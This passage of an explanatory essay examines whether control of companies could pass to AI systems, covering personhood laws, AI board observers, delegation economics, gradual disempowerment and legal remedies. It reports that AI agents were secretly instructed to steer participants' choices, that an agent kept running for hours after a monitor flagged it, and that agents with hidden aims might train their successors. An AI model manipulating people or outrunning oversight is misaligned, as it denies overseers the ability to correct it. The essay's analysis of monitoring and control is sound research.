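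París's objection would also apply to ordinary companies, which are not conscious either. Nissen's is harder to answer, because under the bill creditors could recover money mainly from the company's assets.

The committee ended the August 11 hearing without setting a date for its next meeting, and EFE still described the proposal as a bill on September 27. A rival draft in the Cámara de Diputados, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also provide for automated companies, but its title and stated subjects include "human responsibility".

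### States that say no

Three American states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, in a single sentence that also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". In 2023 North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person. In 2024 Utah forbade government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, plants, bodies of water and much else. The lists in the Idaho and Utah laws suggest that legislators there were at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of rivers as about AI.

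Such laws would do little against Bayern's technique, because it relies on the LLC being a legal person, and North Dakota's definition of a person still includes organisations. The Delaware draft is slightly more exposed because it counts an AI agent as a "person" wherever the word refers to an AIC's manager. Even so, a court in Idaho or Utah could recognise the AIC as a company without giving its agent any legal status.

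Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would deny AI systems personhood and bar them from serving as a director, officer or manager of a company. Any such appointment would be void. Delaware's natural-person rule covers directors but not officers. The Ohio bill will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it before its session closes at the end of 2026.

Even if Ohio enacted the ban, it might not apply to a Delaware AIC that did business in Ohio, since courts usually let a company's home state decide who can manage it. The ban also would not prevent an Ohio company from appointing a human manager who followed an AI system's every recommendation.

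### AI systems with board titles

A few organisations have announced AI board members without waiting for the law to change. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had given a program called Vital a seat on its board and an equal vote. Vital analysed data on life-science companies to help the firm choose investments. Vital was never a director under Hong Kong law, and the firm treated it as an observer.

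Vital nevertheless had some power. The firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, later said that the human directors had agreed not to make investments that Vital didn't support. That amounted to a veto, which is more powerful than a single vote on an ordinary board. But it depended entirely on the directors' promise, which they could withdraw at their next meeting.

In 2024, International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, named an AI system called Aiden Insight as a board observer. Aiden Insight could analyse data and advise during meetings but had no vote so, like a consultant, it could influence decisions only if directors chose to listen.

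In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that its board had gained a voting member called SKAI, an AI system trained on the fund's records and Kazakh law. Kazakhstan's statute on joint-stock companies allows only individuals to be directors, so it is doubtful whether SKAI's vote would count if it were decisive. No decision is publicly known to have depended on its vote. The government owns the fund and can presumably remove SKAI at any time.

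None of the three systems could have resisted removal. Vital is still the most useful case for judging the natural-person rule, because a board gave it a veto without being legally obliged to follow a program.

### Whether directors should have to be human

One argument for dropping the rule against AI directors is that it hides who runs a company. A company that wants an AI system to run its affairs can appoint a human director who signs whatever the system recommends. Shareholders then see only the human's name on the register, which doesn't show that the system is making the decisions. Registering the system as a director would at least disclose its role.

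In *Boards-R-Us* (2014), Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson argued against the rule that only humans can be directors. They reasoned that companies already hire firms to audit their accounts and argue their cases, so they should be able to hire a firm to serve as their board. Such a firm could employ full-time specialists and would have its own reputation and money at stake. Their proposal wasn't about AI, but the firm could let an AI system do most of the board's work while the firm itself remained liable for the result. That would answer the objection that an AI director couldn't be held liable, without making the software a legal person.

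An AI director might also do the job better in some ways. It could read all ninety pages of the factory paper, and it wouldn't owe its seat to a friendship with the chief executive. John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller expected AI to reduce many of the usual conflicts between managers and shareholders. In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), they argued that the harder problem would then be which goals a company run by AI pursued and how it treated everyone else.

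The usual defence of requiring directors to be human is deterrence. A human director who loots the company can lose money, reputation and sometimes liberty, while software has none of these. But that threat is already weak for Delaware's directors, and lawmakers could replace much of it by making the operator liable or requiring insurance. Deterrence is a stronger argument against AI directors with no solvent person behind them than against AI directors in general.

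A stronger reason to require human directors is that they can refuse to follow a model. If one model sat on many boards, an update to it could shift the votes of all of them at once, as it could for funds that share a voting model. Human directors who rely on that model may well follow it too, but each of them can stop without anyone's permission. Shareholders can question them, and a court can order them to testify about why they voted as they did.

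Supporters of dropping the rule can reply that shareholders could still vote an AI director out, but this assumes the shareholders are independent of the director. An AI system can't own shares, but under the Delaware draft an AIC could own ordinary shares if its stated purpose allowed it, though it couldn't own another AIC. If AICs ever operated outside the sandbox, one could hold most of the pump maker's votes and elect AI directors that ran on the same model as its own manager. The only person able to overrule them might then be whoever controlled the AIC's single member.

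## The case that control would pass through operational dependence

Control of a company can also move through operational dependence, which is a company's inability to function or change course without a particular system, supplier or group of people. This requires no vote, new contract or change in the law. Suppose the pump maker lets an AI system schedule its factories, order parts and set prices, and within four years the people who used to do this work have left. The nine directors are still human and still answer to the shareholders. They have the right to switch the system off, but if they did, production would stop within days and nobody at the company would know how to restart it.

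For control to pass through operational dependence, sensible owners would have to hand over many decisions and then find it too expensive to take them back. Economists had explanations for both steps long before anyone could hand such decisions to software.

### Why owners would let authority go

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an owner and an agent (in economics, anyone who acts for someone else) consider several projects that look identical until someone investigates them. The owner finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. If the owner finds out, they pick the project that suits them best, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent finds out, the owner approves the agent's proposal, because a project chosen blindly could be disastrous. If neither finds out, no project goes ahead. The agent therefore gets its way with probability (1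 − E)e, which measures its real authority.

Suppose the pump maker's board takes the role of the owner, on behalf of the shareholders, and its AI system takes the role of the agent. At first the directors have their own information about 60 per cent of decisions and the system has information about 50 per cent, so the system's real authority is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Some years later, the directors face far more decisions and have their own information about only 10 per cent of them, while the system has information about 95 per cent. The system's real authority has risen to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, although the board's legal powers have not changed.

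The board's payoff depends on α, the fraction of the time that the system prefers the same project as the board. The board's favourite project is assumed to be worth 100. In the simplest version of the model, the system's choice is worth nothing to the board when their preferences differ. The board's expected payoff, before subtracting anyone's effort costs, is then 100 × [E + (1 − E)eα].

| | Board informed 60%, system 50% | Board informed 10%, system 95% |
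|---|---|---|
| System's real authority | 0.2 | 0.855 |
| Board's payoff if interests agree 90% of the time | 78 | about 87 |
| Board's payoff if interests agree half the time | 70 | about 53 |

If interests agree 90 per cent of the time, the board gains about 9 while controlling much less. Owners who are neither lazy nor deceived can therefore have good reasons to give up authority. The two arrangements are equally good for the board when interests agree about 76 per cent of the time. Studying decisions takes up directors' time, which lowers that threshold. If the better-informed board spends 10 more on staying informed, it falls to about 61 per cent.

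The model also shows why a board might stop informing itself about decisions. Being informed about a decision is worth 100 × (1 − eα) more to the board than being uninformed. With 90 per cent agreement, that value falls from 55 to 14.5 as the system improves, so a director with ten other papers to read might reasonably skip this one. With 50 per cent agreement, it falls only from 75 to 52.5, and a board that knew this would probably keep reading. A board is worst off if it believes agreement is 90 per cent when it is really 50. It expects 87 and gets 53, when it could have had 70 by staying informed. Since it has its own information about only one decision in ten, it also has few chances to discover the mistake.

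Aghion and Tirole gave another reason for delegating, which is that subordinates investigate less when they expect their boss to overrule them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this to AI and notes that, paradoxically, an owner might do better by staying uninformed, because that makes a promise not to interfere believable. This is less convincing for today's AI systems, because how thoroughly a system investigates depends mostly on the records it can read and the computing power its operator pays for. Directors can therefore study its proposals without making it investigate less. If the board stayed informed 60 per cent of the time while the system reached 95 per cent, the board would get about 94 with 90 per cent agreement, which is more than in either column of the table. The argument for delegating to an AI system therefore rests mainly on the demands on directors'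 attention, which grow when decisions are urgent or numerous.

An outside firm that ran the factories with its own AI system would also have to decide how much to tell the board. In the model, an agent gains from a better-informed owner only if the share of its possible benefit that it gets when the owner chooses is greater than the agent's own chance of being informed. Suppose the firm gets 60 per cent of its possible benefit when the board chooses. If the firm has a 50 per cent chance of being informed, it does better by helping the board understand the factories, but if that chance is 95 per cent, it does better by keeping quiet.

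### When taking authority back costs too much

Aghion and Tirole also considered an owner who lets the agent act without approval but can stop a project afterwards, at a cost. Such an owner intervenes only when the loss from leaving the project alone is larger than the cost of stopping it. The more a company depends on a system, the more it costs to replace, and the larger the losses the company has to tolerate. If replacing the planning system would cost the pump maker $40 million, its directors might rationally tolerate decisions that lose the company $30 million.

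The sociologist Richard Emerson set out the basic logic in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). One party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. The other party is more dependent the more it wants what the first provides and the harder that is to get elsewhere. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied similar reasoning to whole organisations, an approach now called resource dependence. An outsider has influence when it supplies something the organisation needs to keep going, has discretion over who gets it, and faces few competitors. How much the organisation spends on it matters less. Electricity, for example, may be a small part of an office's budget, but few offices can work without it.

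An AI system could easily become as necessary as electricity, but it can't decide whether or on what terms it is supplied. Its developer can raise the price, move to another customer, change the model or withdraw it. Competition limits the developer's power, since several companies sell comparable models and the pump maker might be able to switch within months.

One objection to the whole argument is that a company can depend on a supplier without being controlled by it. A power company could shut down almost any factory, but it doesn't choose what the factory makes. Dependence on an AI developer might be similar. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system, unlike electricity, supplies judgement, so its developer can affect a customer's decisions without threatening to cut off service.

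A supplier that does make threats is engaging in what economists call hold-up, which means using another party's costly dependence to extract better terms after the dependence has formed. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian analysed it in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). In their example, a publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day to use a printing press that its owner has already installed. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can therefore go back on the deal and offer slightly more than $3,500, and the owner will still accept, losing almost $2,000 a day to the publisher.

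The supplier would have the advantage over the pump maker. If leaving would cost the company $40 million and a rival charges the same fees, the supplier can demand almost $40 million extra over the life of the contract before leaving would save the company money. Long contracts with fixed prices make it harder to demand more, and a developer with thousands of customers would damage its reputation by overcharging one of them. The historical evidence for hold-up is also disputed. Klein and his co-authors used it to explain why General Motors bought its supplier Fisher Body in 1926, but Ronald Coase and other economists re-examined the records in 2000 and rejected that account.

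Hold-up normally lets a supplier charge more, which doesn't give it control of its customer. But the supplier could ask for power over decisions instead. If it held some of the pump maker's shares, it might offer to keep its price down in return for the kind of veto over factory sales that section 122(18) allows. The veto would remain after the company stopped depending on the supplier's system.

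In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales described how employees can gain power through access, which they defined as the ability to use, or work with, a critical resource. An employee with access gains no new rights over the resource but can learn to work with it so well that the company would struggle without them. Since employees can always quit, they control whether the company keeps that skill. For example, a planner who has spent ten years learning the quirks of one foundry has a lot of bargaining power.

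An AI system has the same access but no right to quit. It may learn the foundry's quirks faster than the planner did, but that knowledge is kept in stored notes, records and adjustments to the model, and whoever holds those has the bargaining power. If the pump maker keeps them on its own computers, it can give them to a replacement system. If the developer holds them in a form that no other model can use, the developer has the leverage the planner had. People inside the company can also gain power this way. Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that AI agents move leverage to whoever sets their objectives and permissions. On this view, the person who writes the planning system's instructions may have more power over the plan than the executive who signs it. Nobody has tested the framework in a company, but the claim is plausible.

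These theories therefore imply different holders of control. An AI system can have real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, simply because it knows more than the board. But only someone who wants something from the company and can withhold what it needs can use dependence as a threat. For now, that describes developers and operators much better than AI systems.

A more optimistic view of delegation is that a company can adjust an AI system's authority as it learns how good the system is. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) models a company that gives the system's recommendation a weight between 0 and 1 and gives the remaining weight to an independently checked alternative. Dixon compared ways of setting the weight in simulations. By Dixon's own measure, continual adjustment scored best when the AI system was fragile, improving or good. When the system was persistently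 poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly back to the alternative did better.

Dixon's method works only while the company still has another source of plans. Once the pump maker's planners have left, giving the AI system a weight of zero leaves the company with no production plan. The method is a good description of a company that has avoided operational dependence. Keeping a second source of plans is expensive during the years when the first seems to be working well.

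### Who decides what is on the menu

A board may make the final choice, but from a list that an AI system wrote, as when a nominating committee works from a system's shortlist. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system can gain real authority over a decision if it proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, even when managers sign off.

Park is mainly concerned with the developer's influence over that list. A company that rents a model can change the instructions it gives the model, but it can't undo the developer's training. Park uses the term "behavioural feasible set" for the recommendations a model can still make after training, and tested how narrow that set was.

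The test used 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and must either halt production or continue and monitor it. Developers typically train models to favour the cautious option. Park posed each dilemma 50 times in neutral terms, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, such as a warning that the company would go bankrupt within months unless it cut costs. Park counted a reversal when a model that had favoured the cautious option chose the other one more than half the time under pressure.

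OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reversed in 15 of 60 combinations of dilemma and pressure, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed in one. Neither reversed on physical safety or honesty. To isolate the effect of the final stages of training, Park compared versions of Meta's small Llama model with and without them. The version without them reversed in 20 of the 30 cases where it had started out cautious, and the version with them reversed in 5 of 57.

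Park explains the pattern by how far a model has to move to reverse its choice. If it chooses the cautious option with probability p under neutral wording, its distance from an even split is −½ ln[4p(1 − p)], which is 0.51 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.99. The trained Llama reversed at least once in two of the four dilemmas with the smallest distances, and in none of the nine with the largest. A company can therefore use a model's answers under neutral wording to get some idea, before any crisis, of how hard its choices would be to reverse.

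In a second experiment, the two Llama versions ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions. The untrained version put shareholders first 69 per cent of the time and customers first 8 per cent. The trained version put shareholders first 28 per cent of the time and customers first 42 per cent. Neither version treated the groups equally, and a company that adopted one of them would take on that version's priorities without having chosen them.

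The experiments are better evidence that the models resisted pressure to change their recommendations than that such systems could control a company. The models were small, and their developers have since built better ones. The pressure was a single sentence, and a company could put much more in its instructions. A manager might also welcome a system that refuses to gamble on contaminated food. Park fixed both options in advance, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a system chooses the options itself. They do show that two suppliers' systems can differ a lot in which recommendations they will give, and any such difference would affect the advice given to a board that had stopped thinking up its own options.

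### Gradual disempowerment

The pump maker could escape a stubborn or greedy supplier by switching to another, but it would still depend on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, is about this wider dependence. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to keep them running. Votes and laws help keep institutions responsive, as does the ability of workers to quit and of citizens to withhold cooperation. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, institutions have less need of people and so less reason to consider their wishes. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and every step can look sensible to the people who take it.

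Competition would be the main pressure on companies to hand decisions to AI systems. Suppose the pump maker's managers take a week to review each price change, while a competitor lets an AI system reprice every hour. The competitor wins customers, and the pump maker's managers must either review less or explain the losses to shareholders, who would probably tell them to review less. Once AI systems at suppliers and customers also make decisions hourly, a company that wanted to return to weekly reviews would find it very hard to do business. Employees would also lose influence. An executive with a reckless plan currently needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may object or resign. If AI agents did the work, the executive would need far fewer people.

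A common objection is that AI systems that reliably did what their users wanted would solve much of the problem. Shareholders could ask their own systems to examine the pump maker's accounts and warn them if they were losing control, which is more than most shareholders can do now. Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) compares objections of this kind to a shell game. When people are asked how humans would keep control of the economy, they tend to rely on the state, and when asked about the state, they tend to rely on some other institution that AI would also be changing.

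In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that competition rewards giving up control. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and that organisations will take decades to absorb the technology. The first argument is strong for a manufacturer, where one bad order can stop a production line. It weakens as systems make fewer mistakes, because human checking benefits a company mainly by catching them.

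Competition would also hurt a company whose AI system pursued something other than profit, so shareholders might keep getting their dividends. But they could still lack control, like the scattered shareholders Means studied in 1929, who received dividends from companies they couldn't direct. The new element in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that managers could end up in the same position.

Nobody has measured this process in companies. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a version of it in public institutions, where people keep their formal authority but lose the expertise to challenge AI systems. In the simulation, standard safeguards delayed the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but did not prevent it. These figures depend on the equations Sahoo assumed and can't be used to predict how quickly a company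 would change.

### What AI developers have already delegated

The best figures on delegation come from AI developers, which have the most capable systems and the strongest reasons to use them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It adds that a system able to design its own successor without help doesn't exist yet and isn't inevitable.

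*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses "handoff" to mean the transfer of AI research and development at these companies to AI agents. It distinguishes between doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do and what to approve. Handoff would be complete when agents developed their successors without humans directing, doing, reviewing or authorising any of the work. According to the paper, leading developers expect complete handoff between 2027 and 2028.

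AI agents already do most of the work in some parts of AI companies. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. In November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such figures measure the quantity of work, and that it is uncertain how they relate to research progress.

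People review very little of this activity. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000. That is at most one in a million of all transcripts, though this figure understates the checking because the monitors have already picked out the suspicious ones.

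Operational dependence on AI is least advanced in decision-making. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Work counts as led by Claude when AI agents complete most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct and approve the results. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company found no measured part of the work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

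The 26 per cent estimate is better evidence that Claude has gained real authority over the many smaller choices inside a task than that developers are increasingly handing off decisions about safety and deployment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* draws the second conclusion in its opening summary, but it later reports that people still set the overall direction and make the important decisions to go ahead or stop. Even so, a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is very fast.

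Pistillo and colleagues expect growing pressure to remove the remaining human steps because of Amdahl's law, under which the steps that are not sped up limit how fast the whole project can go. Suppose a project takes 90 hours of work and 10 hours of human review. Dropping the review would save a tenth of the time. If agents then cut the work to one hour, dropping the review would shorten the project from 11 hours to one. Anthropic has reported that about 80 per cent of the time in Claude sessions is spent waiting for human input, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has already become Anthropic's new bottleneck.

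AI systems may also influence the decisions that people still make, which matters for a company that relies on human approval. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each participant worked with an AI agent secretly instructed to favour one option. The participants chose that option 86 per cent of the time, but it is hard to tell how much the agents influenced them without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway.

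Human review can also be too slow. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years, although a company would surely review faster in an emergency.

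Pistillo and colleagues fear above all that a developer could unknowingly hand its research to agents with aims of their own, which might then train their successors to share those aims. Their remedy is disclosure. They want a US government centre for AI standards to write rules under which developers would report the following:

| What developers would report | How they would measure it |
|---|---|
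| Whether reviewers catch problems | Share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and people |
| How quickly people respond | Time from an agent's action to a fix |
| How independently agents do research | Level of automation for each kind of task, marking lines of research in which agents lead every task |
| What agents can use without permission | Computing power, training runs and tests available to them |
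| Which decisions only people may make | A list of those decisions |
| Whether people judge proposals for themselves | Share of deliberately flawed proposals that people reject |
| Whether the limits hold | A description of each case in which an agent made a reserved decision |

Planting flaws to test reviewers is practical and has a good precedent. American airport security adds images of fake weapons to screeners' X-ray displays to see how many they spot. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate real performance, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. No developer has published results from such tests of its human reviewers.

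Disclosure wouldn't stop a developer from delegating. Unless a regulator had the power to intervene, a company could report that its staff had approved every flawed proposal and carry on as before. Pistillo and colleagues also want independent assessors to check the reports. That may be a good rule, but they work for Apollo Research, which already tests developers' monitoring systems and could gain business from it.

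Pump makers have more time than AI developers, because their agents can't yet do 90 per cent of a foundry's work. But a pump maker that relies on a rented model also relies on whoever decides how to train that model. If the model's developer had handed that decision to AI agents, the pump maker could switch suppliers, but it would first have to know that this had happened.

### Whether anyone should want a handover

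In November 2026, leading figures in AI argued publicly about whether handing over power to AI could ever be desirable. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The usual argument for that view is that if a system reliably made better decisions than people where lives were at stake, insisting on a human decision would lead to more deaths.

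Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the opposite side. Wang warned against a "handover" of society and Altman against a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). They object to people no longer being in charge, so better decisions wouldn't resolve their objection.

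Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he wants people to surrender their free will, a view the report had associated with his company. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling the suggestion "absurd". He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that he accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

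Amodei said he would never hand over the governing of society to AI, but he saw particular kinds of work differently. His examples, in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He thought giving AI more independence was clearly desirable in many such cases and would save many lives. But he thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to protect jobs or to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

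Amodei, Wang and Altman all say they oppose letting AI govern people, but their statements don't settle how much of a company an AI system should run. Closing a factory can change a town more than most local laws do, yet today a board elected by shareholders makes that decision, without any democratic process. Amodei's distinction is also hard to apply inside a company, because running one consists largely of tasks like those on his list. The pump maker's directors could delegate purchasing to an AI system this year, pricing the next and production planning the year after, with a good reason each time, without ever voting on whether it should run the company.

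## The case that existing law and ownership keep control with people

A sceptic can accept that the pump maker's directors may one day approve nearly everything an AI system recommends, and still deny that the system or its supplier controls the company. The system owns no shares, so it can't elect directors, and it can't be one in Delaware, Germany or Australia, where only human beings can hold that office. People gave the system its authority and can take it back, and the directors remain liable for the work they delegate. If the supplier demands too much, its rivals would compete for the company's business. If the wrong people take over the boardroom, a court can restore the rightful board. On this view, people who defer to software still have their powers and can start using them again whenever they want.

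These premises depend on different conditions. The law alone determines whether an AI system can own shares or sit on a board. Taking back its authority or suing a careless director also requires owners to notice a problem in time. Changing suppliers works only if the company can keep operating during the change.

The purely legal premise is the most secure, but lawmakers could weaken it. Delaware's proposal to allow AI-run companies would do that, although the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether such companies would protect their owners from liability as intended (Jenkins 2026, *Alternative Entities*).

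### Authority on loan

Agency law governs when one person, the agent, can make commitments for another, the principal. An agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. An agent has apparent authority when outsiders reasonably believe the agent is authorized, also based on what the principal has said or done. Suppose the pump maker tells its purchasing manager to spend no more than $50,000 on any order, but has paid for the manager's larger orders for years. If the manager orders $200,000 of steel, the manager lacks actual authority, but a steel supplier that had no reason to suspect the limit can probably still hold the company to the contract.

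An AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense, because it isn't a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that American courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. If a company's purchasing program orders the steel, the order is the company's. Delaware and nearly every other state have adopted a uniform act under which programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed its terms. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal made the airline pay.

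All this supports the sceptics. The purchasing program has no legal right to stay in use, and the board can disconnect it without anyone's consent unless a contract requires it.

But disconnecting a program doesn't undo what it has already done. In 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine let one trader's program sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but in 2020 the Singapore Court of Appeal held that it had no right to, even though software alone had made them. An outside operator can also keep apparent authority after losing actual authority. If the pump maker dismisses an operator that buys its parts but doesn't tell the parts makers, those suppliers may be able to enforce orders the operator places the next day.

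A company can nearly always end an agent's authority, even if it has to pay damages for breaking a contract. The main exception is a power that protects the holder's own interest, such as a lender's power to sell mortgaged property. Delaware also lets shareholders grant irrevocable proxies to someone with a sufficient interest in the shares or the company. An operator that had lent the pump maker money might therefore hold a power that nobody could withdraw until the company repaid the loan.

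### What a board can't give away

Delaware limits how much of its role a board can give up. A board committee can't change the bylaws, for example, or approve a merger that needs a shareholder vote. Courts also apply a broader rule against directors abdicating their duties. *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956) concerned an agreement that bound a group of oil company directors to vote as the group decided, with an arbitrator to break deadlocks. The Court of Chancery refused to enforce it because it took away too much of the directors' duty to use their own judgement.

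*Grimes v. Donald* (1996) shows how much freedom a board can give a chief executive without breaking this rule. The chief executive of DSC Communications had a contract that let him leave with a large payment if he believed in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably with his management. A shareholder put the possible cost at $20 million and argued that the board had given up its power to manage. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed because the board could still overrule the chief executive, although it might have to pay for doing so.

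By that reasoning, a court would probably strike down a contract that required the pump maker's directors to adopt every plan an AI system produced, unless the charter or section 122(18) allowed it. A contract that only made rejection expensive would probably survive. A court could do even less about the $40 million cost of replacing the planning system, because that cost comes from how the company works, not from a contract.

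The threat of personal liability is meant to make directors supervise what they delegate. But section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most large companies have adopted such a clause. Directors are also protected when they rely on others in good faith, so a director who simply trusts a planning system too much is unlikely to have to pay damages.

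Shareholders also need enough information to sue. Delaware's Senate Bill 21, which became law in March 2025, changed the rules on deals involving conflicts of interest and on shareholders' demands to see company records. The state's Supreme Court upheld it in February 2026. The Delaware law firm Potter Anderson, in its *2025 Year in Review*, welcomes the certainty the law gives companies and says shareholders keep important ways to get information. But the law now generally limits their demands to formal records such as minutes and board papers. The pump maker's shareholders could probably get the ninety-page paper on the factory, but probably not the logs of the system that wrote it.

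### Restoring the rightful board

If two groups claim to be a company's board, section 225 of the Delaware Code lets a shareholder or director ask the Court of Chancery to decide between them. The court determines whether someone validly became, or stopped being, a director or officer. It rules quickly and leaves related disputes for other cases. If the answer depends on who owns the shares, section 227 lets the court decide who can vote them. While the case is pending, the court can order the people running the company to leave things largely as they are.

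*Ami Shafrir Berg v. Shai Bar-Lavi and Saul Bienenfeld* (Will, 2026), a case from March 2026, illustrates the procedure. Will had to decide who controlled Tracki, Inc., which sold tracking devices. Shai Bar-Lavi had founded an Israeli company, Vestigo, that claimed to own Tracki. Ami Berg, an investor in Vestigo, ran the devices' marketing on Amazon. By 2024 Tracki's products brought in about 90 per cent of Vestigo's revenue, and the two men had fallen out.

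On August 20, 2025, two weeks before he was due to lose access to Tracki's systems, Berg signed documents that dismissed Bar-Lavi and the company's lawyer, Saul Bienenfeld, and made himself the only director and officer. Five days later he asked the court to confirm this. His claim rested on a stock ledger and a written consent dated February 8, 2019, which gave him all 200 of Tracki's shares. Berg said he had mislaid the memory card that held these records and had found it in an empty suitcase in April 2025.

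A forensic expert compared the consent with one that Bienenfeld wrote in July 2020. The two matched except in the passages that favoured Berg, which were in a different font. Berg's document therefore couldn't date from 2019. Berg had also spent years signing papers that treated Vestigo as Tracki's owner, including documents for a bank loan.

The other side's records were not much better. Bienenfeld had backdated his 2020 document to February 2019, and it issued 1,500 shares when the charter allowed only 200. He also admitted making false sworn statements to the court. Will rejected Berg's claim and ordered him to pay only half of his opponents' legal costs because of their own misconduct.

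The ruling came seven months after Berg sued, and it supports the sceptics' claim that courts can recognise a false claim to control. It also shows how much the remedy depends on a company's own records. Nobody had ever properly elected Tracki's first directors, so Will could rule that Berg was not the sole director but couldn't identify a lawful board. The Delaware case also didn't settle who had the company's digital assets, which a court in Tel Aviv had ordered Berg to return the previous September.

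Sidley's *Fake Corporate Records, No Control* concludes that corporate records carry weight in such disputes only if they are credible. A more careful forger would have matched the fonts, and an AI system that kept all of a company's records could make false ones consistent with each other. Delaware has let companies keep their share registers on a blockchain since 2017. This makes later tampering harder, but *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (Enriques and Zetzsche, 2020) points out that it doesn't ensure the original entry was true.

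Section 225 is much less useful when nobody disputes who the directors are. If nine validly elected directors follow an AI system's every recommendation, the rightful board is already in office, so the court has nothing to restore. The court can reject a forged consent or settle a disputed vote under Section 225, but the procedure does little about board capture or operational dependence. It also depends on people obeying the judgment, and people in day-to-day control of companies have sometimes defied those with the legal right to decide.

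### Who chooses the software

Enriques and Zetzsche thought the prediction that technology would make boards unnecessary rested on a "tech nirvana fallacy", the habit of comparing an imagined perfect machine with real, fallible people. Boards exist largely because managers' interests differ from shareholders', and software doesn't remove that difference, because someone still selects the software and decides what data it receives. The important question for them is whether "the human being that selects or controls the firm's tech" has a conflict of interest.

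One of their examples is executive pay. Suppose the pump maker's chief executive picks the system that advises the board on salaries. The supplier knows that the chief executive chose the system and will decide whether to renew it, so the supplier has a reason to build something executives like. The system might process all the data correctly and still recommend overly generous pay. Directors might also question it less closely than they would the chief executive, because a machine seems objective.

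They also argued that AI couldn't replace a board's judgement, because past data can't settle whether to enter a new market or dismiss a chief executive, and because someone has to face the public after a scandal. When Wells Fargo admitted to opening about 3.5 million accounts without customers' knowledge, the bank had to answer to Congress as well as its regulators. This part of the argument has weakened, because it was mainly about programs that judge new cases by their resemblance to old ones, and current models can also reason about unfamiliar cases. The argument about conflicts of interest doesn't depend on how good the software is.

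That argument only partly supports the sceptics. It implies that people will control a company's AI systems, but those people may be managers who use the systems to get their way with the board and the shareholders. In *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana* (2020), a short summary of their article, the two professors concede that handing corporate control to machines might finally solve the problem, but add that by then people will "have more pressing issues to worry about than corporate governance".

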